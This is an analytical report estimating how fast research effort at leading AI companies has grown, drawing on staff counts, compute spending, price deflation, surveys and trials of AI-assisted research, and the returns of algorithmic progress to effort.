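Because the outside group is much larger, the companies' own growth rate is a good approximation only if they can use very little of the outside researchers' work. But the formula assumes that an outside researcher whose work they can use contributes as much as an employee. If employees contribute more, for example because they have far more compute for experiments, the result moves towards 2x.

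A rise in secrecy would slow the growth of usable effort. If the usable share fell from 50% to 40% during the year, effort would grow by only 1.1x, even if the companies doubled their research staff, because part of their hiring would only replace ideas they used to get from other researchers. Rivals that keep their results from one another also repeat each other's experiments, so adding up the research staff of all the leading companies overstates the effort behind any one company's models.

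## Research spending and the compute it buys

Staff counts leave out the largest item in an AI company's research budget, the computing power its researchers use. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year since ChatGPT's release, but staff and compute together, each weighted by its cost, have grown about 3.2x a year. The second figure is less certain because outsiders have to estimate the company's research spending, its split between staff and compute, and changes in the price of each.

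### Where the spending figures come from

Anthropic's spending is the best documented because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares. Its October 2026 prospectus reported $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A week later, Anthropic added the third quarter, when it spent $9.863 billion, more than in the whole first half, according to a profile by the research firm Sacra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives $433 million for 2023.

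| Period | Anthropic's compute spending | At an annual rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43bn | $0.43bn | Epoch AI |
| First nine months of 2025 | $4.4bn | $5.8bn | Sacra |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4bn | $13.6bn | Calculated from Sacra and EconoTimes |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6bn | $22bn | Calculated from Sacra |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9bn | $39bn | Sacra |

From 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual rate of spending rose 91-fold, or 4.2x a year. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI in November 2026, reported similar growth of 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic's growth has been very uneven, with spending rising about 75% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

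Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main numbers from OpenAI's leaked, audited 2025 financial statement: $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs, with nearly half of the costs paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The payments to Microsoft are close to the $16 billion the press had reported as OpenAI's cloud bill for the year. But the match may be partly coincidence, because OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and rents computers from other companies.

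Sometimes a supplier's filing reveals a customer's spending. Quartz (2026) found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use two of SpaceX's data centres. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays its other big suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although more than 40% of its revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces.

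Most older figures come from the press, and Anthropic's accounts can be used to check how accurate such reports are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) cited reports that Anthropic was spending about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and would spend $6 billion in the second. The actual amounts were about $3.4 billion and $5.6 billion. Errors of that size are small compared with a yearly quadrupling of spending.

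Another method estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the power capacity of its data centres. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix that Nvidia sold that year (*AI Chip Users Documentation*). It then divides the added power by what each type of chip draws once installed in a server. This gives the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or growth of 4.1x a year. Dividing OpenAI's cloud bill by a plausible hourly rent per chip gives a broadly similar total.

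The estimate uses the chips' peak speeds, which they don't reach in practice. It also leaves out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks would add about 25%. Both choices affect the estimated level of compute more than its growth rate. Even the level is very uncertain for Google DeepMind, because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and for ranking content. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the division's share between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, a range too wide to calculate a growth rate from.

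### Research and serving customers

All of these totals include the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI separated research compute from inference compute for Anthropic in 2025, using figures from The Information. Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion, so its expected costs were $9.7 billion. Epoch AI counted the $4.1 billion spent on training models as research compute. It counted the direct costs of serving customers as inference compute. These were $2.7 billion, or 60% of revenue, because the gross margin was 40%. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and other expenses.

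Research therefore took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending that year. The split is rough because the direct costs of serving customers can include things other than compute, and the $4.1 billion may include AI systems working on research as well as training runs. The numbers were also the company's own projections from December, though its revenue projection was close to the $4.585 billion it later reported.

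Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish a detailed breakdown of their spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Awesome Capital's *Compute Costs More Than Talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's comparison of them with Anthropic. Compute made up 57% to 70% of total spending at the three companies, and research compute alone made up 58% at Z.ai and 42% at Anthropic. The figures cover the first half of 2025 for Z.ai, the first three quarters for MiniMax and the full year for Anthropic. Because they cover only a single period for each company, they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

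The evidence on OpenAI is harder to reconcile. You's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) found that research used most of the company's compute that year. But Where's Your Ed At's *Am I Meant To Be Impressed* reports that OpenAI spent $3.648 billion on inference at Microsoft in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's total cloud bill for 2025 averaged about $4 billion a quarter, which would leave almost nothing for research. Perhaps that quarter's bill was well above average, or the inference figure includes models that OpenAI ran for its own researchers. Research's share of compute may also have fallen sharply as ChatGPT grew.

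A falling research share would slow the growth of research compute, just as it does for research staff. A hypothetical drop in Anthropic's research share from 60% to 40% in a year would turn 4x growth in total compute into 2.7x growth in research compute. The 4x and 3x growth rates could therefore be well above the growth rate of research compute, at least in years when sales rose sharply.

### What the research compute is used for

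Most research compute goes to experiments, and only a small part to the final training runs that produce released models. Cunningham and colleagues collected the available estimates. Josh You found that final runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used public filings to find similar ratios at Chinese companies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) also found a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

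The published training cost of a model is therefore a poor guide to what a company spent on working out how to build it. If the 10% figure is typical, total research compute costs about ten times as much as the final runs. Research compute can then also stand in for experiment compute without much error. Even if the share of final runs doubled from 10% to 20% in a year when research compute grew 3x, experiment compute would still grow 2.7x.

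You's "experiment" category includes all training that didn't directly affect the weights (the internal numbers) of a publicly released model, from small tests of new ideas to huge runs that failed. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows the mix.

Researchers' pay is the other large part of research spending. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that it made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would leave roughly two thirds for compute. That estimate covers older models, but the newer accounts are compatible with it. Anthropic's costs in 2025 included $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.9 billion for everything except research compute and inference. Compute would have been 59% of research spending if all of the $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, and 74% if half had. The true share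 should be above 59%, because the $2.9 billion also paid for salespeople, rent and the outside firms that supply training data.

Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute made up 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending and used the midpoint, 67%. At Z.ai, research compute was 58% of total spending, so it must have been at least 58% of research spending.

### From dollars to effort

Dollars measure effort badly when prices change. If a company pays its researchers 20% more, its spending rises but it has no more researchers. If chips become cheaper, the same budget buys more experiments. The correction is simple in log points. Spending on each input is its price times its quantity, so growth in spending on that input is growth in price plus growth in quantity. Cunningham and colleagues average this over all inputs, weighting each by its share of spending, and rearrange:

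growth in effort = growth in research spending − growth in input prices

The price term is a weighted average in which compute has about twice the weight of pay. Statistical agencies publish indexes for adjusting wages or equipment costs for price changes, which economists call deflation. But Cunningham and colleagues find that no existing index fits AI research, where compute prices have fallen quickly and wages haven't. They ask each company to publish its total research spending and its own price index.

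The price of buying compute can fall while the price of renting it rises. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. Yet in the first months of 2026, the hourly rent of a chip rose by about 30% as Anthropic and OpenAI rushed to secure more capacity. Newer chips do more computation per dollar of purchase price, but owners can still charge more per hour when chips are scarce.

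The table applies the formula to a company whose research spending triples in a year, assuming that compute is 67% of the spending and that pay rises 20%. The 20% figure is invented.

| Price of a unit of computation | Growth in input prices (log points) | Growth in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, as each dollar buys 30% more | −0.12 | 3.4x |
| Stays the same | 0.06 | 2.8x |
| Rises by 30% | 0.24 | 2.4x |

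The same tripling of spending can thus mean that effort grew anywhere from 2.4x to 3.4x. The top row is the most realistic for the years to 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year, while its compute spending grew 3x by You's estimate. The periods don't match exactly, but the difference is close to what a 30% annual improvement in chips would produce.

The last quarters of 2026 may look more like the bottom row. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending was under short-term contracts, which the company said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. If the premium was 50%, that $5.0 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought under multi-year contracts, and the quarter's $9.9 billion of compute was worth $8.2 billion at multi-year prices. If Anthropic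 had no short-term contracts a year earlier, a fourfold rise in spending would then have been a 3.3-fold rise in computation, before counting any improvement in the chips.

Pay is also difficult to deflate, because much of it comes as shares. Epoch AI's totals for company expenses include shares given to staff, according to Awesome Capital. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, so giving a new employee the same number of shares would have added several times as much to recorded expenses by the later date. Companies can grant fewer shares as the price rises, but there is no reason to expect this to offset the increase exactly. Headcount is therefore a better measure of the quantity of staff than the wage bill, despite its own problems.

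### The spend-weighted index

One can avoid deflating by measuring the input quantities directly and averaging their growth rates, weighted by cost share. Strictly, each input's weight should be its elasticity, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input and the same amount of everything else. Nobody has measured these elasticities inside an AI company, but Cunningham and colleagues prove that they equal the cost shares if the company gets its research at the lowest possible cost.

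Suppose the company uses a quantity Xᵢ of each input i, at a price pᵢ, to produce an amount R of research effort. The proof has four steps.

1. At the lowest cost, every input yields the same extra research per dollar, so pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ, where ∂R/∂Xᵢ is the extra research from one more unit of the input and μ is the same number for all inputs.
2. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives spending on the input. Dividing by total spending gives its cost share, Sᵢ, and μ cancels: Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ)Xᵢ / Σⱼ(∂R/∂Xⱼ)Xⱼ.
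3. If doubling every input doubles R, a result known as Euler's theorem makes the sum in the denominator equal to R. The cost share is then (∂R/∂Xᵢ)(Xᵢ/R), which is the elasticity.
4. Growth in R is the sum of each input's growth times its elasticity, so growth in R = Σᵢ Sᵢ × growth in Xᵢ.

The assumption in step 3 is harmless because research effort has no natural unit, so we can define it as doubling when all inputs double. If twice the effort then yields less than twice the discoveries, we account for that in the relation between effort and algorithmic progress.

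Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since November 2022 make a convenient example. They put compute growth at 1.3 log points a year (3.7x), staff growth at 0.85 and the cost share of compute at 0.67:

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.87 + 0.28 = 1.15 log points, or about 3.2x a year

Compute contributes three quarters of the total because it has the larger share and grows faster. Even with no new staff, the formula would give 2.4x.

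These inputs are flawed because the 1.3, which Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's annual spending on compute, measures growth in dollars, while the 0.85 measures growth in people. If each dollar bought 30% more computation every year, the quantity of compute grew by about 1.56 log points and effort by 3.8x. But Epoch AI's newer estimate of OpenAI's spending growth is lower, at 3x. Combining that estimate with the price correction gives effort growth of 3.3x, almost the same as the original result.

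| Inputs | Growth in compute (log points) | Growth in staff (log points) | Compute's share | Growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's central values | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 3.2x |
| Lowest compute share | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 3.1x |
| Highest compute share | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 3.3x |
| Correcting for cheaper compute | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 3.8x |
| Newer spending estimate, also corrected | 1.36 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 3.3x |
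| Researchers grow only 1.2x a year | 1.30 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 2.5x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.10 | Any | 3.0x |

The cost share is the hardest of the three inputs to observe, but it hardly affects the result, and the growth rates matter more. Cunningham and colleagues arrive at 3x by setting the growth of both staff and compute to 3x, so the shares have no effect. For staff, this is the top of the 2–3x range they cite. For compute, they use an estimate that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3x a year. Epoch AI has since reported that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. But worldwide capacity is a poor proxy for the capacity of the leading companies. OpenAI's grew about 4x in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

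Every row of the table also uses growth in total compute, or a rough equivalent, in place of growth in experiment compute. If OpenAI's research share fell as much as the 2025 figures suggest, all the OpenAI results are too high. Halving the research share over three years would lower annual growth in research compute by 0.23 log points and reduce 3.2x to 2.7x.

The two-input version leaves out purchased data, for which Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any spending estimates. It also gives no separate weight to the inference compute that AI systems use when they do research, which was reasonable for 2022 to 2024, when AI systems did little of the research.

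### When cost shares mislead

Companies don't adjust their mix of people and chips every day, though the proof requires it. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed compute and infrastructure contracts worth about $895 billion, some of which run until 2045. If a company has committed to more chips than its researchers can use well, compute will make up a high share of its costs even though extra compute adds little. But if a company wants to rent more chips at its contract price and a shortage prevents it, extra compute is worth more to its research than the cost share implies.

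The prices may not be ordinary market prices either. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of compute, so the price Anthropic pays for chips could partly reflect the terms of Google's investment. The details that Strauss and O'Reilly want disclosed would help show whether it does.

Wrong weights have a limited effect on the estimated growth of research effort. As long as the weights are positive and add up to one, the estimate must lie between the growth of staff and the growth of compute, which are 2.3x and 3.7x a year in Ho and Whitfill's figures. If the true elasticity of compute were 0.4 instead of 0.67, effort would have grown 2.8x a year.

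The shares also may not stay fixed over several years. If compute spending grows by 1.3 log points a year and staff by 0.85, with pay unchanged, the compute share would rise from 67% to 76% after one year and 83% after two. It would stay constant only if pay per employee rose by 57% a year. Over a long period one should therefore recalculate the weights each year, as statisticians do for price indexes. The correction is small here, since a compute share of 83% gives growth of 3.4x instead of 3.2x.

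The index is least reliable if researchers and compute can't replace each other. If each researcher can use only a fixed number of chips, then once a company has enough chips for its staff, more chips add nothing, and research effort grows only as fast as the staff, at 2.3x a year. The index would still give 3.2x, because the cost shares assign most of the weight to compute.

By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's compute spending per employee grew by more than half every year. A company trying to save money wouldn't keep buying chips its researchers couldn't use, so this growth is some evidence against the extreme case. But each researcher may also have needed more chips, because a method that works in a small model has to be tested again in each larger generation. The extra compute would then have kept the same researchers productive, and counting it as growth in effort would overstate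 how much the company's research grew.

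## Reports and studies of AI doing part of the research

Headcounts no longer capture all the labour in AI research, because AI models do some of the work. Estimates from 2026 suggest that a researcher who uses the latest models produces between 1.4 and 4 times as much as one who uses none. The evidence comes from company records, surveys and controlled trials. The trials have the best design and found the smallest effects, but they tested tools that are now about a year old or older, on programmers outside the leading AI companies.

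### Company records

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Outsiders can't tell how large it was, since it could have risen from 0.02% to 2% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the announcement, think AI labour's share of research spending is still low, and they keep their estimate of effort growth at 3x. Some of this compute would otherwise have run experiments, so research effort grew less than the use of AI did.

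OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more informative numbers on coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little help. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's total working time. But running time measures only activity, so an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing an important bug.

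The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference compute a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. If both figures cover the same people, the average researcher used at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. That is comparable to a salary, although running the models presumably costs OpenAI less.

The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, and did very little high-level planning. Researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that researchers also had much more compute than in 2025.

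According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's prospectus put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September 2026. The two figures may not cover the same code. The 80% figure includes only code merged for production use, and Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

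The share of code that an AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does. If a researcher decides what to test, has Claude write the program, and interprets the results, Claude has written 100% of the code but done perhaps a third of the work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to cover the rest of the job. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating. The task list probably comes from Favaro and Wright's breakdown of Anthropic's research, which gives more weight to tasks that take up more of the staff's time.

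An AI rater may be too generous to work by a model of its own family, or may miss guidance that researchers gave each other in conversation. The jump from 1% to 26% may also overstate how abruptly Claude's contribution grew. If a task counts as led by Claude once Claude does more than half of it, a small improvement can change how the whole task is counted, and many tasks may have crossed that threshold between February and August.

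Companies decide which of these numbers to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Tadepalli adds that each developer reports different statistics, so OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays and Anthropic's 26% aren't comparable.

### Why faster coding raises research output by less

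Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the working week on coding and 60% on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the same work takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of a week, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even if coding took no time, output would rise only by a factor of 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, as human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

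The effect on growth is also temporary unless the AI tools keep getting better. If a company doubles its research staff and gets the 1.43-fold improvement in the same year, its research labour grows about 2.9x that year. If the staff doubles again the next year and coding gets no faster, growth falls back to 2x.

Researchers write more code when code takes less effort to produce, whereas the example assumes that they keep doing the same mix of work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this shift to estimate productivity at Anthropic, where engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If half of a researcher's time originally went to coding, and every project needed a fixed ratio of code to other work, code output could at most have doubled. Since it rose 8-fold, researchers must have switched to work that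 uses more code.

Kwa's simplest formula is U = M^β, where U is the growth in a researcher's output, M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that originally went to coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold. This result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code, and the estimate is 2.75x. If code is a good substitute, researchers now spend most of their time coding, so a fivefold speed-up is enough, and the estimate is 2.9x.

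The quality of the extra code matters more. In an early METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.8 times as long as a person's would be, the real increase in code was 4.4-fold and the gain in output only about 2x. Some of the new programs are also barely useful. Kwa mentions a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody at METR would have written by hand. Considering all this, Kwa's personal estimate is about 2.5x, though some colleagues disagree.

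Counts of code seem to be becoming less useful for measuring productivity. According to Infobae's report on the prospectus, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa's formula would convert that to a 6.7-fold gain in output, up from 2.8-fold one quarter earlier. Researchers are unlikely to have more than doubled their productivity in three months, so either Anthropic changed what it counts or much of the additional code is worth little.

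By the same reasoning, if Claude did its 26% share of the work instantly and people had to do the rest, output would rise by a factor of at most 1/0.74, or 1.35. This assumes that every task has to keep pace with the others. Tadepalli instead assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, which raises the limit to 2.2x with his central parameter. Claude also speeds up work that people lead, so its total contribution could exceed either number.

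### Surveys of researchers and engineers

A survey can cover all of a person's work, including tasks that a codebase doesn't record. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

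AI can speed up work by more than it raises the work's value, because people use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Doing all of that week's work without AI would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the person can truthfully report being 3.9 times faster, even if the website wasn't much needed. In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

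METR's respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold in March 2027. Growth in research effort depends on the change from one year to the next. If staff doubled each year, research labour would grow 3.1x in the first year, when AI's multiplier rises 1.54x, and 2.5x in the second, when it rises only 1.25x. By these estimates, AI's contribution to growth would shrink even as its contribution to each person's work kept rising. This is only an illustration, because the 2025 figure relies on respondents' memory and the 2027 figure on their guesses.

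Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without any AI. Most of METR's respondents would not have had access to that model yet. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude extra projects such as unneeded websites, but METR suspects that respondents to such polls include them anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than 4x.

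Several signs suggest that self-reported gains are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents put their gain at 10x or more on at least two questions. METR was able to look up the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew that developers in an earlier trial had overestimated their gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected.

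### Controlled trials

METR's trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Because the choice was random, the two groups of tasks should be equally hard on average, so any difference in time comes from the AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

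AI tools have improved so much that the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of their usefulness, but it is still the best evidence on how far people can misjudge their own productivity. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
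| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Tasks took less time with AI in the second trial, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

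Leaving out a few tasks can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.6 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured saving is 4%. Including the tenth raises it to 20%, because AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 88.4. METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the time saved. It also had trouble measuring time when developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

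METR is considering other designs. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks, but the tasks may not resemble their real work. Having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also solve the problem of missing tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part.

Anthropic also tests models without any people involved. It gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test compares models well because the task never changes, but somebody has already chosen the goal and how to measure success.

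Claude is weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, that copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 60% of the week that isn't coding consists largely of such choices, AI has so far sped up that work much less than coding.

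### From faster researchers to faster research

Doubling researchers' output does not double a company's rate of progress, because the researchers still share the same computers for their experiments. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That can be true even if the 4x figure from the staff poll is right.

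Sources disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Kwa cites a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress rises with the 0.55th power of researchers' speed, so they would need to work 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses about 5 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic has said that the gain would have to be roughly ten times what it observes, which would be around 40x if it observes 4x. Redwood Research considers that far too high. The table shows what each view implies if progress rises with a power of researchers' speed, as in Greenblatt's rule.

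| Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up if researchers are 2.5x as fast | Overall speed-up if researchers are 4x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| 5x | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 40x | 1.2x | 1.3x |

Only one of the six results reaches 2x. The choice of row changes the result about as much as the choice between Kwa's estimate and the staff poll. Nobody has directly measured how progress depends on labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

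METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the one close study by outsiders. It draws on employee interviews and on internal data that the company provided from mid-August to late October. According to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason.

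This is consistent with Anthropic's view that AI has not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. METR compared the present with a year earlier, when researchers already had some help from AI, and not all of the increase came from AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was using compute at more than six times its 2025 rate, and its staff had grown too. If AI accounted for 60% of the acceleration in log points (a made-up share for illustration), it made progress 1.5 times as fast, and the other inputs accounted for the remaining acceleration.

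METR is independent of Anthropic, so its estimate deserves more weight than the company's own. But readers can't check how METR reached it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

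## How much algorithmic progress each doubling of effort has bought

Each doubling of research effort on AI has probably come with at least one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Economists call this number of efficiency doublings the returns to research, r, and calculate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. In a comparison by Tadepalli, the central estimates of r for AI software all lie between 0.8 and 4. Both growth rates are uncertain, and many calculations combine rates from different years or different groups of researchers.

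### The equation behind the estimates

Most of these estimates rely on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it gives the speed at which efficiency improves:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, and R is research effort. The other three symbols are constants:

- δ (delta) sets the overall speed and depends on the units in which one measures effort.
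- λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41%.
- β (beta) reflects how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, a constant research staff produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is positive, the improvement shrinks as efficiency rises.

Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. both show how to calculate the ratio of λ to β from two growth rates. The derivation has four steps.

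1. Divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of efficiency: g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).
2. Take natural logarithms: ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A.
3. Work out how fast each term changes. ln δ is constant, ln R rises at the growth rate of effort, g_R, and ln A rises at g_A. The yearly change in ln g_A is therefore λg_R − βg_A.
4. If progress runs at a constant rate, g_A doesn't change, so λg_R − βg_A = 0. Rearranging gives r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

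Both growth rates must be measured in log points. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or 1.58. One doubling of effort then corresponds to 1.58 doublings of efficiency, or a tripling.

Two growth rates are enough to estimate the ratio r, but not λ and β separately. For example, r is 1 whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5. But if a company suddenly doubled its effort, progress would at first be twice as fast in the first case and 1.41 times as fast in the second. Ho and Whitfill point out that some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. They find this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is more reliable than the separate estimates of λ and β.

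Step 4 also requires steady progress. If progress is speeding up, dividing the growth rates understates r. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year and effort 2.3x, with λ equal to 1. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 1.32. But if the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 20% a year, the expression in step 3 equals 0.18 instead of zero, and r is 1.10/(0.83 − 0.18), or 1.69. Ho and Whitfill assume steady progress but call the evidence for it quite weak, partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress.

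### How fast efficiency has grown

Many calculations of r use progress of 3x a year. The figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli reports, the paper found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is progress of 2.7x, or 0.99 log points, a year, so rounding to 3x raises each of these estimates of r by 11%. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Because its newest models are from 2023, it is better evidence about past progress than current progress.

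*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes in its estimate some gains from post-training, the later stages that make a model better at following instructions and solving problems. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the estimate as 3x a year, and Cunningham and colleagues give it as 3.5x. Tadepalli gives it as 1.27 log points, or 3.6x, with an interval equivalent to 2x to 37x. Ho's interval is almost the same, 2x to 40x, so the three figures are probably one estimate rounded differently.

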